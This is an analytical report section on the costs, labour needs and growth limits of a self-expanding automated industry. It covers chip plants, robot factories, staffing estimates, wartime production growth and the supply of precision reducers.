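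Plants for older generations of chips cost less but are still large. TSMC's first plant in Kumamoto, Japan, cost about $8.6 billion and has a planned capacity of 55,000 wafers a month. Each wafer is a silicon disc, 300 mm across, on which the plant makes chips. The cheapest way to get a working chip plant may be to buy an old one. In 2025 SkyWater, an American chipmaker, paid roughly $90 million for a plant in Texas that uses 200 mm wafers.

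| Plant | Cost | Yearly output | Approximate time to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge chips: TSMC, Texas | $22.6 billion | – | Production planned for 2031 |
| Older chips: TSMC, Kumamoto | $8.6 billion | 660,000 wafers | 2.5 years |
| Steel from ore: Formosa Ha Tinh | $11 billion | 7 million tonnes | 4.5 years |
| Steel from scrap: Nucor, Missouri | $250 million | 320,000 tonnes | 2 years |
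| Aluminium: Alba's sixth line | $3 billion | 540,000 tonnes | 2 years |
| Aluminium: one modern cell | $6 million as a share of a full smelter | 1,100 tonnes | – |
| Solar panels: First Solar, Alabama | $1.1 billion | 3.5 GW | 2 years |
| Solar panels: a hundredth of that size | $70 million by the 0.6 rule | 35 MW | – |
| Machine tools: large factory | On the order of $100 million | 1,000 machines or more | 1 to 2 years |
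| Machine tools: general workshop | $1 million to $3 million | Made to order | Months |

### Minimal Fab and home-made chips

To make a chip plant as small as possible, AIST, a Japanese public research institute, developed Minimal Fab, a line of small machines that process one half-inch (12.5 mm) wafer at a time. *Minimal Fab with a Complete Isolation between Man and Product* (Hara, Khumpuang and colleagues, 2016) describes machines 294 mm wide, 450 mm deep and 1.44 m high. The system doesn't need a clean room because it keeps people and wafers completely apart. It also draws patterns directly on the wafer, without the expensive masks that other plants use.

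Hara and colleagues aimed for a thousandth of the investment in a normal large plant. SemiMedia's *Mini Fab brings new options to semiconductor production* (2020) gives a starting price of $5.8 million, compared with up to $10 billion for a TSMC plant that processes more than 100,000 wafers a month. That is about 1/1,700 of the price, but the output is smaller by an even larger factor. A 300 mm wafer has 576 times the area of a Minimal Fab wafer. If each small wafer passed through the slowest machine ten times, for one minute each time, a line that never stopped would finish about 4,400 wafers a month, with the same total area as 7.6 large ones. Even at this optimistic speed, its capital cost per unit of wafer area would be nearly eight times that of the TSMC plant.

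The chips are also much simpler. The Japanese space agency used the line to make a working test chip with about 1,000 transistors and two layers of aluminium wiring (JAXA, 2019). Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, had about 2,300. AIST had automated the line enough for a circuit designer to make a chip alone. Frost & Sullivan's *Minimal Fab Technology* lists the difficulty of making transistors smaller as an obstacle to adoption, but estimates that the system uses only a tenth of the power of a conventional plant. Japan revived the technology in 2024 to train chip workers (Shen, *Japan restarts minimal fabs to train semiconductor talent*).

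Sam Zeloof, a hobbyist, has made chips with even less, using second-hand and home-made equipment in his parents' garage. By 2021 he had made one with 100 transistors. Its smallest features were about 10 micrometres wide, roughly the same as in Intel's 1971 chip. He started with bought wafers that already had some of the necessary layers. Minimal Fab also relies on outside suppliers for its wafers and chemicals, so neither example shows that a seed could make chips from raw materials.

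### Which chips a seed needs

A seed needs several kinds of chip, some much easier to make than others. Motor drives need power transistors, which can be large and simple. Valves, furnaces and machine tools need controllers. The 6502, a processor used in early home computers, had about 3,500 transistors and could run a simple machine. A kilobyte of the usual fast memory, at six transistors per bit, adds about 49,000 transistors. Even this basic controller would have about 50 times as many transistors as JAXA's test chip. A seed could split the circuit among many chips, or use an old full-size plant, which could make the controller easily.

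Making AI processors is far beyond any small plant. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres of silicon, while a whole Minimal Fab wafer has an area of only 123 square millimetres. A seed on Earth would therefore buy its AI processors or use a remote data centre, as the Autofac does. A seed that relied on a remote data centre would stop if it lost its connection, so it would probably need some bought processors on site for urgent control.

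### Would chips hold back an automated economy?

A single seed would use a negligible share of the world's chips. Chip supply would matter much more if a whole economy of robots tried to double every year, and forecasters disagree about whether production could keep up.

The strongest reason for doubt is the construction lag. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman, said in 2026 that a new plant takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full production, with "no shortcuts" (quoted by SemiWiki). If the total lag is four years and capacity has to double every year, the plants being built or brought to full production at any moment must have 15 times the industry's current capacity. A three-year lag would require seven times current capacity, and a five-year lag 31 times. TrendForce reports that TSMC's investment in 2026 will add little to output that year and only slightly more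 in 2027.

New chip plants also need machines, and toolmakers take time to expand production. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of EUV machines and delivers around 50 a year. Tokyo Electron, another toolmaker, began building a $728 million factory in June 2025 that is due to open in summer 2027, according to Digitimes' *Tokyo Electron to triple output with US$728 million smart fab*. If chipmakers had to wait for such a factory before they could equip a new plant, the time needed to build the factory would partly add to the time needed to build the plant.

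Chipmakers can still expand quickly when demand is high. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* reports that TSMC now builds or converts nine plant sections a year, up from four, and plans to increase capacity for its newest chips by 70% a year until 2028, doubling it every 16 months. But those chips have only just entered production. Combined capacity for the two previous generations is growing by 25% a year, doubling about every three years. Terafab aims to reach a million wafers a month, but only after 2032, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk’s Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032*.

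Some people doubt that chips will be a serious limit, because making them takes only a small share of total capital. TSMC plans to invest $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026, and the whole chip industry perhaps $200 billion. That is below 1% of the roughly $30 trillion the world invests each year in buildings and equipment. With a four-year lag and one doubling a year, chipmakers have to order plants for an economy 16 times as large as today's. Sixteen times the present share would be about 11% of all investment, which is expensive but affordable. A robot economy might also need more chips per unit of output than today's, and the national-accounts model of maximum growth includes a cost for them.

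Most controllers, sensors and motor drives don't need the newest chips, and plants such as Kumamoto can make the older kinds without EUV machines. Older processes could also produce AI processors, but these would use more silicon and much more electricity for the same work. Existing plants can also be partly converted from one process to another, since TSMC's 3nm process reuses 85 to 90% of the tools from its 5nm process.

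Chip plants would take a small share of investment, so the world could afford enough of them, but that doesn't make the first ones open sooner. If full automation arrived unexpectedly, a shortage of AI processors could slow growth for several years. If chipmakers expected it and ordered early, the lag in opening plants would mostly raise costs. Chips therefore seem more likely to delay rapid growth than to prevent it.

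### An indicative price for a seed on Earth

These plant costs can be used to make a rough cost estimate for a seed that makes its own metals, machines and simple chips. The estimate is a new calculation, not a published one. The seed in this example makes 10,000 tonnes of steel, 1,000 tonnes of aluminium and 10,000 tonnes of machinery a year.

| Part of the seed | Low ($ million) | High ($ million) | Basis |
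|---|---|---|---|
| Steel from ore | 16 | 220 | Formosa Ha Tinh, scaled in proportion or by the 0.6 rule |
| Aluminium | 6 | 70 | Alba, scaled in the same two ways |
| Workshops and robots | 50 | 300 | One third to twice the value of a year's machinery |
| Simple chips | 6 | 90 | Minimal Fab or an old full-size plant |
| Chemicals | 34 | 170 | 20 to 100 small units at $1.7 million each |
| Total | About 110 | About 850 | |

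The workshop figures are based on an assumed value of $15 per kilogram of machinery, which makes a year's output worth $150 million. The $15 figure and the number of chemical units are guesses.

The total leaves out land, mines, electricity supply, AI processors, and plants for copper, glass, plastics and rubber. It also leaves out the cost of developing machines to run and repair all this without workers, which could exceed everything in the table. A first attempt would probably also cost more than established plants do. The total is therefore a rough minimum for the listed equipment, and a complete seed could easily cost several billion dollars.

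Even so, the range has a large effect on growth. If the seed used all its machinery to copy itself, it could make $110 million worth of equipment in about nine months, but would need nearly six years to make $850 million worth. In the expensive case, the owners would do better to buy metal than to make it. That would save $290 million in plants and cost only about $10 million a year at ordinary prices. The seed could then replace its own value in less than four years.

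## How much human labour remains

All the plants priced so far employ people. If a seed needs more workers for every new plant, its growth depends on the supply of labour, however cheap its machines are.

An automated industry uses four kinds of labour. Engineers design its machines and software, builders construct and test the seed, operators and technicians run and repair the machines, and people outside the industry make the things it buys.

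Published estimates usually count only part of the human labour needed. Metzger and colleagues leave out both development and the remote operators of their lunar machines. Binder's growth model contains no human labour, because it describes an economy in which machines already do all the work. Companies count the staff of their own factories but not their suppliers' staff. People's Daily Online's *Humanoid robots fuel growth of related industries* (2026) describes a garment worker in Shanghai who sews protective suits for humanoid robots, a job that no robot factory's headcount would include.

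Even at a single site, it can be unclear which workers to count. Hyundai's $7.59 billion Metaplant, a car factory in the US state of Georgia, will employ 8,500 people at full size, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, but only 2,600 of them will build cars. If the plant reaches its planned output of 500,000 vehicles a year, it would make 192 per person building cars, or 59 per employee.

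### Fanuc's robot factories

Japan's government studied unmanned factories from 1973 to 1976. Freitas and Merkle report that the planned factory would run day and night with a crew of ten, do the work of a conventional factory with about 750 workers, and make some 2,000 different parts. Self-reproduction was one of the stated goals. The study led to a seven-year research programme that cost 12 billion yen, then about $57 million.

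In January 1981, Fanuc, a Japanese maker of robots and machine-tool controls, opened a $38 million factory near Mount Fuji where robots made other robots. The factory ran without people for one or two shifts out of three. Fanuc expected 100 staff to produce robots and electronics worth $70 million in the first year, or $700,000 per person. Within five years, it expected 200 staff to produce $300 million worth, for which an ordinary machine factory would need more than ten times as many people.

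Those figures were forecasts, and the factory failed commercially. Fanuc shut it and started again in April 1998 with better robots. In the new plant, a two-armed robot with a 3D camera and six force sensors assembles smaller robots from parts. The 1981 forecast is also a poor guide to copying time, because part of the $70 million annual output was the cost of materials and components that Fanuc had to buy. Comparing that output with the plant's $38 million cost therefore underestimates the time the plant would need to pay for a copy of itself, at less than seven months.

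Today Fanuc's machining plants can run unmanned through nights and weekends, according to FANUC's *Introduction of Factories*. Robots also cast, press and paint parts, and do every step of making the amplifiers that drive Fanuc's motors. People still work beside robots to assemble heavy parts and the spindles of machine tools. Haas, an American toolmaker, had a similar division of work in 2000. Its machine shop ran a second shift almost without people, while its assembly department worked a single shift. Automation has therefore gone further in cutting metal than in assembling machines, both of which a seed has to do.

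*More Robots = More Jobs* (Anderson, 2014) reports that Fanuc had more than 2,700 robots at work in 20 factories in 2014. By its 750,000th robot, the company was making about 8,000 a month, according to the International Federation of Robotics. At that rate, it could replace all 2,700 in about ten days. But its factories could not double in ten days, because they also need buildings, machine tools, supplies and staff. Doubling times calculated from robot production alone are therefore far too short.

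Fanuc also continues to hire as it expands. Its planned $90 million site in Michigan should add 225 jobs, according to Drives & Controls' *Fanuc plans to invest $90m to expand US robot production* (2026).

### "Lights-out" factories in 2026

A "lights-out" or "dark" factory can run with nobody on the floor. Singh (2026), in *Where are We in Lights-Out Manufacturing in 2026?*, finds that this works best for large numbers of nearly identical products. A machining cell that makes one part for weeks can run overnight by itself. Frequent product changes cause trouble, and so does a single clamp that drifts out of position. Workshops that make small batches of many different parts rarely earn back the cost of the extra sensors and automatic inspection.

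This is a problem for a small seed, which would have to make many kinds of part but only a few of each. In a larger seed, each machine could make longer runs of the same part. Better AI would also help, because variety brings unexpected changes that require judgement.

Maintenance is the other weak point. Factories can use software models of their machines to predict wear, but Singh reports that most of these models are still pilot projects. Many only display sensor readings, so a person has to read them and decide what to do.

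Xiaomi's smartphone plant in Beijing is one of the best-known dark factories. It cost 2.4 billion yuan (about $343 million), and its 11 lines can make more than 10 million phones a year, according to *Inside Xiaomi's near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds* (Huy Duc, 2026). People load components into machines, move finished phones to the packaging equipment, and supervise and maintain the plant. SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone* puts automation across the production line at 81%. Neither account gives the number of staff, which would measure the remaining labour better than a percentage of automated steps.

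Machine tools matter more than phones to the seed of a self-expanding industry. Xinhua's *Visiting "Dark Factories"* (Wu and Hong, 2026) describes a workshop in Shenyang where driverless carts and robot arms supply more than ten large machine tools that run day and night. Each worker used to look after one or two machines and load them by hand. A manager there says the automated line has raised efficiency by 50%. If he means output per worker, the same output still needs two thirds as many workers as before.

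Wu and Hong also visited an ore-processing plant owned by the steelmaker Ansteel. Robots inspect and clean the plant, and nobody works on the floor, but part of the labour has only moved to a control room 2 km away, where the operators sit.

### Robots that help to make robots

On 12 September 2026, the Chinese robot maker UBTECH began production at a factory in Liuzhou that can make 10,000 humanoid robots a year, one every ten minutes. According to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026), UBTECH's own robots work there alongside human staff, stacking and unstacking goods, loading machines and carrying parts. Kanchwala writes in *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory* (2026) that the robots "assist" with manufacturing, testing and storage.

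At ten minutes each, 10,000 robots take 1,667 hours, or about 208 eight-hour shifts, so a factory could meet the planned output working ordinary hours. Running day and night, the same line could make more than 50,000 a year. Demand is also small so far, since UBTECH sold only 921 full-size robots in the first half of 2026.

People's Daily Online describes in more detail the human work at another 10,000-robot factory, run by DF Primo Robotics in Foshan. Driverless carts deliver the parts. Technicians then work with automated equipment to assemble the arms, legs, torso and head, connect the wiring and calibrate the sensors. Finally, they push each robot firmly to check whether it keeps its balance. Each model needs its own calibration because the industry has no common standards for components. Freitas and Merkle listed wiring and fitting sensors among the jobs that were still largely manual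 in 2004.

| Factory | Investment | Planned yearly output | Staff | Work done by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fanuc, 1981 | $38 million | $70 million of robots and electronics | 100 | Supervision |
| Hyundai Metaplant | $7.59 billion | 500,000 vehicles | 8,500 | Monitoring and delicate handling |
| Xiaomi, Beijing | $343 million | 10 million phones | – | Loading, supervision, maintenance |
| UBTECH, Liuzhou | – | 10,000 humanoids | – | Production alongside robots |
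| DF Primo, Foshan | – | 10,000 humanoids | – | Assembly, wiring, calibration, testing |

In late 2026, robots reliably perform tasks that engineers have set up in advance, such as welding, painting, loading machines and placing electronic components. Newer robots that learn from recorded demonstrations can also handle less orderly objects. Binder gives the examples of folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes, which these robots do with ordinary cameras and simple grippers.

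Factories use humanoids and similar robots mainly to move things. In July 2025 the Chinese company AgiBot livestreamed its robots doing real factory tasks for three hours, less than half a shift, and a car-parts supplier then bought some, according to the Shanghai government's *Shanghai-made robots become full-time factory workers* (2025). Hyundai plans to use humanoids from 2028 to put parts in the order its assembly line needs them, and expects them to assemble components by 2030, according to Axios' *Hyundai plans 30,000 humanoid robots a year for factories by 2028* (2026). None of these examples shows robots finding a fault in another machine, taking it apart and repairing it, which full automation would require.

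### Staff for ten million robots a year

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate how many people it would take to make 10 million humanoids a year. They assume that human engineers, managers and workers run the factories.

Denain and Rivière start with RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot plant owned by the American company Agility Robotics, which has a target of 10,000 robots a year. They assume that the plant will reach 60% of that target, or about 0.09 robots per square foot a year. Making ten million robots a year would then require 110 million square feet, the area of about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. If each factory takes 2,000 people to build, the total is 40,000 construction workers.

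The paper estimates the number of operating staff by comparison with two kinds of factory. Battery factories employ about as many people as it took to build them, which would imply 40,000 staff. Car factories employ two to three times as many people as it took to build them, which would imply 80,000 to 120,000.

The construction figure depends on floor space. UBTECH's factory has 14,000 square metres for 10,000 robots, or about 0.066 robots per square foot. At that density, the factories would need about a third more floor space in total.

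The operating figure is probably too low. Scaling up RoboFab's planned staff of 500 by floor area gives about 790,000 people. Denain and Rivière mention that RoboFab's staffing would put the total above the car-factory range, but they expect large factories to need fewer people per robot. Hyundai's 59 vehicles per employee would imply 170,000 people if a humanoid took as much work to build as a car. Tesla's Texas factory employed roughly 20,000 people in 2024, so 20 such factories would employ 400,000.

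None of these totals includes suppliers' workers. In the American car industry, parts makers employ about twice as many people as vehicle assembly plants, and steelworks, chip plants and mines employ additional people.

Assembly staff would be a small obstacle if robots were as capable as people. Factories making 10 million robots a year would need less than five days to build replacements for 120,000 workers, and about a month for 790,000. The staffing estimate therefore matters most before robots can do the work.

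### The smallest self-sufficient community

Another way to estimate the necessary labour is to ask how few people could maintain their own technology. Answers range from about a hundred to a billion.

Salotti (2020), in *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet*, arrives at 110 people for a settlement on Mars that gets no further help from Earth. He compares the working time that each settler has with the time needed for every essential activity. A group of n people can survive if

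Σ r_i / n^(α_i) < T

Here r_i is the number of hours a year that one person living alone would need for activity i, and T is the working time available per settler. The exponent α_i measures how much time people save by sharing and specialising. They save none if it is 0, and if it is 1 the whole group needs no more hours than one person would.

One person would have to work about 59,000 hours in each Martian year, which has only 16,487 hours. With 110 people, each would have to work about 6,800 hours, roughly half of them on social activities such as raising children, health care and culture.

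Salotti seems to have miscalculated T, the share of time available for work. He assumes that people spend 41.7% of their time sleeping, eating, washing and resting, and that a quarter of the population cannot work. T should then be three quarters of the remaining 58.3%, or about 44%, but he takes three quarters of the 41.7% and gets 31.25%. Adding up the hours in his tables gives a minimum of about 250 settlers with his value of T and about 93 with the corrected one. Neither matches the published minimum of 110.

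The estimated hours are a much larger source of uncertainty. Salotti gives the chemical industry 5,640 hours for one person and an exponent of 0.6. For 110 settlers, that is about 37,000 hours per Martian year, so ten people working ordinary full-time hours on Earth would have to make all the settlement's chemicals. By the same calculation, about three would make all its solar cells. If the exponent for industry and energy were 0.45 instead of 0.6, still within the range Salotti allows for most of these activities, the corrected minimum would rise from 93 to about 215.

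His settlers also manage without computers, robots or LED lights. They live under a shared dome, grow food in greenhouses and build simple vehicles, and he expects them to take centuries to reach a modern society. The estimate is for survival with a short list of products and would not apply to an industry that makes its own robots.

The physicist Gerard O'Neill gave a much higher figure in the 1980s. Metzger and colleagues report that he thought a colony in orbit would need more than 10,000 people in manufacturing before it could pay for itself. Making a colony profitable takes more people than keeping it alive, and O'Neill didn't consider replacing workers with robots.

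The science-fiction writer Charles Stross estimated in 2010 that it takes 100 million to one billion people to maintain all of today's technology, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?* (2010). The upper figure covers North America, the European Union, Japan, Taiwan and the industrial parts of China. Crooked Timber's *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation* later estimated about 600 million, starting with a United States of 400 million people and adding its foreign suppliers and their own suppliers.

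Stross's argument rests on specialisation. In a passage reproduced in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, he estimates that civil aviation alone may need half a million specialists. Even a field with only 500 experts has to train about 20 new ones a year and needs people to teach them. Farrell (2010) replies to Stross in *The Tasmania Effect*, citing a theory that small, isolated populations lose technology because they have fewer skilled people to learn from, so mistakes in passing on knowledge accumulate. Farrell notes that the theory seems to rest more on models than on direct evidence.

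The estimates differ so much mainly because each covers a different list of products. A seed needs more technology than Salotti's settlers do, but it doesn't need airliners or most of what people consume. It would also depend much less on a large pool of experts if AI did the technical work, because one AI model can know many specialities and can be copied without training apprentices. This removes much of Stross's reason for requiring a population of 100 million, but it does not reduce the physical work or the size of the plants.

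### How far a fixed workforce can stretch

Suppose machines take over most of the work in an economy, but people must still do a share h of it, measured in hours at today's productivity. Each unit of output then needs only h times as much human labour as before. If all the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, the same workforce can produce up to 1/h times as much. For example, if people still have to do one task in 20, output can grow up to 20-fold. Binder uses this argument to show that a few tasks that machines cannot do would not immediately stop rapid growth.

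| Share of work left to people | Maximum growth in output | Number of doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 19% | 5.3-fold | 2.4 |
| 10% | 10-fold | 3.3 |
| 5% | 20-fold | 4.3 |
| 1% | 100-fold | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 1,000-fold | 10 |

If the economy doubles once a year, the last column also gives the number of years before it runs out of workers. The 19% in the top row corresponds to Xiaomi's factory, if the factory's 81% automation refers to working hours. Once the economy reaches the limit, output can double again only if h halves or the workforce doubles. Binder expects engineers to have automated the last tasks by the time the economy has grown 20-fold, which would take a little over four years at his growth rate.

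The limit assumes that anyone can learn the remaining jobs. If these are skilled repairs that only a fifth of the workforce can learn, a 5% share allows fourfold growth instead of 20-fold.

It also assumes that h covers all the labour behind a product. Suppose the final factory does a third of the work and its suppliers do the rest. If the factory automates 95% of its share and the suppliers automate nothing, h for the whole chain is still 68%, and output can grow by less than half. Headcounts at individual factories are therefore a poor guide to how far an industry can expand.

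A seed can at first grow faster than the workforce, because it starts small and can hire people from the rest of the economy. A seed that starts with 100 staff and doubles every year would need about 100,000 people after ten years if each machine still needed as much human work. It could hire that many on Earth. It would need 105 million people after 20 years and 3.4 billion after 25, which is nearly the world's entire present workforce.

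If the number of machines grows at a continuous rate g and the number of people needed per machine falls at a continuous rate q, the staff grows at g − q. The staff stays constant only if q equals g, so if the number of machines doubles every year, the number of people needed per machine has to halve every year. If it falls by 30% a year instead, the staff grows by 40% a year (2 × 0.7 = 1.4), and 100 people become about 2,900 after ten years.

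Past improvements were slower. Even Fanuc's optimistic five-year plan of 1981, which called for output to rise 4.3-fold while staff doubled, would have cut labour per unit of output by only about 14% a year. If output doubled every year, a single 50% improvement like the one in Shenyang would let the same workforce keep up for about seven months.

The robotic machining cells that one of Carl Feynman's readers described show how reliable the machines would have to become. If each cell runs for six hours and then needs an operator for 45 minutes, a thousand cells need about 125 people on duty at any time, and a million need 125,000. For the same 125 people to look after a million cells, each cell would have to run for about 6,000 hours, or eight months, between interventions.

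Robots that repair machines would help, but people would still have to deal with the faults the robots could not fix. Unlike software faults, wear and accidents require a separate repair each time.

### People directed by AI

AI may become good at planning and engineering before robots can do all physical work. Forethought expects a period in which AI directs human workers. Workers might carry phones with cameras and microphones, so that AI could watch what they do, advise them immediately and improve the way the whole factory operates. Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold:

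2 (better workers) × 3 (better-run firms) × 2 (more manual workers) = 12

It rounds this down to ten and describes the estimates as uncertain.

The factor for better workers comes from studies in which the best people in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. AI would have to bring everyone up to the top of that range to gain a factor of 2. Forethought also cites American labourers' wages of $13 to $26 an hour, but $26 is only a third more than the midpoint, and wages vary with location and experience as well as output. Advice from AI has little effect where a machine sets the pace.

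Factories have begun to try parts of this. Caixin's *Midea Unveils Groundbreaking AI Factory* (2025) reports that AI glasses guide quality inspectors at a washing-machine factory owned by the Chinese company Midea. The Shanghai government's *Schneider Electric Putuo factory boosts efficiency by 82% with AI-human collaboration* (2026) reports that a Schneider Electric factory in Shanghai raised output per worker by 82% with AI and digital tools. Large gains are therefore possible, but the factory also had a surge in orders, which makes it easier to keep everyone busy. The 82% would also include improvements in organisation, so multiplying it by a further factor of 3 would count some of the gain twice.

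Of the three estimated gains, the threefold gain from better-run firms has the weakest support. Forethought bases it on the difference between top firms and average ones, but top firms often have better machines, more skilled workers and more valuable products as well as better management. Economists typically find that, within a narrow American industry, a factory near the top makes about twice as much from the same inputs as one near the bottom. The gap between the top and the average is smaller, so a gain of 1.5 times is a more cautious estimate.

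Doubling the number of manual workers is realistic. The United States has about 21 million people in manufacturing and construction, out of about 160 million workers, and AI would free many office workers. Whether output would also double depends on the machines. If the amount of equipment stays the same, a common economic rule of thumb is that output rises with the 0.6 power of labour, so twice as many workers produce only about 1.5 times as much. If the new workers run a second shift on machines that are now idle at night, output could come close to doubling. UBTECH's planned output would allow for this.

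Raising both labour factors to the power of 0.6 and multiplying by 1.5 for better management gives a total gain of about 3.4-fold. If the additional people work extra shifts, the gain is about 4.5-fold. Either gain equals roughly two doublings of output, compared with 3.3 doublings for Forethought's tenfold gain.

These gains would raise the limit that leftover tasks place on growth, but not by the full amount. The 1/h calculation already assumes that displaced workers take the remaining jobs, so the gain from having more manual workers must not be counted twice. If AI direction made each person twice as productive at those jobs, a 5% share would allow 40-fold growth instead of 20-fold. At one doubling a year, engineers would have one more year to automate the rest.

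## How fast factories and robots have been built

As long as machines need people, the best guide to how fast an industry can grow is how fast earlier industries grew. In an April 2026 study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière use past expansions to estimate how quickly robot production could rise if robots became able to do most manual work.

### Robot production in 2025 and 2026

They begin with output in 2025 and the trend since 2022:

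| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

Denain and Rivière consider the humanoid trend weak evidence. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. And most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, because the robots can't yet do much useful work. The quadruped trend is more reliable, since customers use these robots for inspection and security. The cheapest quadrupeds now cost about $1,600.

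Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counts more than 22,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports another 16,000 in the third quarter. Shipments had averaged about 11,000 a quarter in the first half, so they were doubling roughly every eight months.

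The largest maker, AgiBot, did not contribute to this increase. Its market share fell from 43% to 28.8%, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. The lower share implies about 4,600 robots in the third quarter, slightly fewer than AgiBot's quarterly average in the first half.

ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports other counts for the first half of 2026, ranging from 19,100 to over 30,000. At one doubling every six months, growth from the lowest count to the highest would take about four months, so the disagreement matters less than it seems.

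Demand for humanoid robots as industrial workers is still small. Counterpoint Research finds that over 60% of shipments in the first half were for entertainment, research or collecting training data. Factories took 13% and warehouses 5%, or about 4,000 robots together. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from parks, shops and other public places, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026).

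Company milestones can also give a false impression of speed. Zhang (2026) reports in *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* that PrimeBOT, a Chinese company, went from its 5,000th robot to its 10,000th in 14 days. A line making a steady 357 robots a day would do the same, but doubling its total again would take 28 days, and the next doubling would take 56. Output grows exponentially only if the company keeps adding production lines.

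### Growth after a sudden rise in demand

Denain and Rivière looked mainly at wars to see how much faster production can grow when customers urgently want more. The table gives their figures for yearly growth before and after demand rose, with the resulting acceleration and doubling time.

| Product | Growth before | Growth after | Acceleration | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 2.2 | 8 months |
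| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 1.7 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 1.4 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | None | 4.65-fold | 4.7 | 5 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | None | 1.7-fold | 1.7 | 16 months |
| Drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 1.2 | 30 months |

Denain and Rivière label the last row as world production of FPV drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera. The label is probably a mistake, because they also write that FPV production rose from artisan workshops to over 2 million a year, and growth of 1.32-fold a year would only slightly more than double output in three years. The row may describe all drones.

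Denain and Rivière take an acceleration factor of 1.4 to 2.2 from the cases they consider most comparable, and multiply the current annual growth of each type of robot by it. Production of wheeled robots, for instance, grows 1.22-fold a year. Multiplying by 1.4 gives 1.7-fold growth, or a doubling time of 16 months, and multiplying by 2.2 gives 2.7-fold growth, or a doubling time of 8 months. The same calculation gives doubling times of 10 to 20 months for robotic arms. Their published doubling times are 10 to 16 months for arms, wheeled robots and drones, and 5 to 8 months for quadrupeds.

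These ranges depend heavily on which cases count as comparable. With the accelerations for drones and rubber included, the doubling time for wheeled robots could be from 5 to 22 months. Rubber is a poor model for a mature product because the industry started from almost nothing. Building that industry took four years, even with government money and wartime urgency.

Denain and Rivière don't know whether wartime cases overstate or understate how fast robot production could grow. A robot that could replace manual workers might attract far more money than any of these products did. But wartime governments could order whole industries to change what they made. American car factories, for example, switched to military vehicles, and production of those vehicles collapsed as soon as the orders stopped.

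### How long factories take to build

A company can raise output somewhat by running its existing lines longer, but after that it needs new factories. Tesla's car factory in Shanghai made its first trial cars eight months after construction began. Denain and Rivière assume that six to nine months is the best achievable time in China, where 10 to 12 months is more usual. In most Western countries, a new factory takes two years or more.

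In the West, converting an existing car plant is quicker than building a new one. Ford's plant in Louisville switched from petrol to electric cars in 8 to 10 months, and Denain and Rivière put the general range at 6 to 10 months. In October 2026, Tesla announced that it had begun producing its humanoid robot, Optimus, in a part of its Fremont, California factory where it used to assemble electric cars.

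Elon Musk wants Tesla to make 20,000 Optimus robots a week by the end of 2027, but expects output to rise slowly, with setbacks, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Tesla lance la production du robot Optimus* (2026). Tesla's quarterly update gives no output target, as EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026) notes. Agility Robotics' RoboFab was designed to make 10,000 humanoids a year, but was making only 150 to 500 a year when Denain and Rivière wrote.

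Weak demand explains part of such gaps, since China already has factory space for more humanoids than its customers want. UBTECH's new factory in Liuzhou can make 10,000 humanoids a year, but the company expects to ship 5,000 of its main industrial model in 2026, according to Counterpoint Research.

If demand were stronger, construction times would matter a great deal. For output to double every ten months, capacity under construction must always be 4.3 times operating capacity if factories take two years to build, but only about three quarters of operating capacity if they take eight months.

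The delay would also slow an industry that built its own factories. Suppose that such an industry can make equipment worth as much as itself in a year, and that each new piece starts work L years after the industry pays for it. Its growth rate g then satisfies

g = e^(−gL)

With no delay, the industry doubles every 8 months. An 8-month delay lengthens the doubling time to 13 months, and a two-year delay lengthens it to 20 months. The effect is smaller if the industry spreads its spending over the construction period, because the average delay is then about half the construction time.

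### Precision reducers

New robot factories also need parts. The world already makes about 7 billion cameras and tens of billions of bearings a year, so robots would hardly affect the supply of either. Denain and Rivière find that precision reducers would run out first.

A reducer is a set of gears between a motor and a joint that converts the motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement an arm or leg needs. A 100:1 reducer makes the joint turn at a hundredth of the motor's speed and, apart from friction, with a hundred times the torque. Humanoids typically use ratios of 50:1 to 160:1 in their arms and 5:1 to 10:1 in their legs, according to Humanoid.guide's *The Humanoid Actuation Report* (2026). The parts that move the joints account for 40 to 60% of the cost of a robot's components.

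Denain and Rivière divide the world's yearly output of each type of reducer by the number in a fairly simple humanoid:

| Type of reducer | Typical use | World output per year | Number per humanoid | Maximum humanoids per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | Joints that carry heavy loads, such as the thighs | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal | Elbows | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave | Wrists and fingers | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

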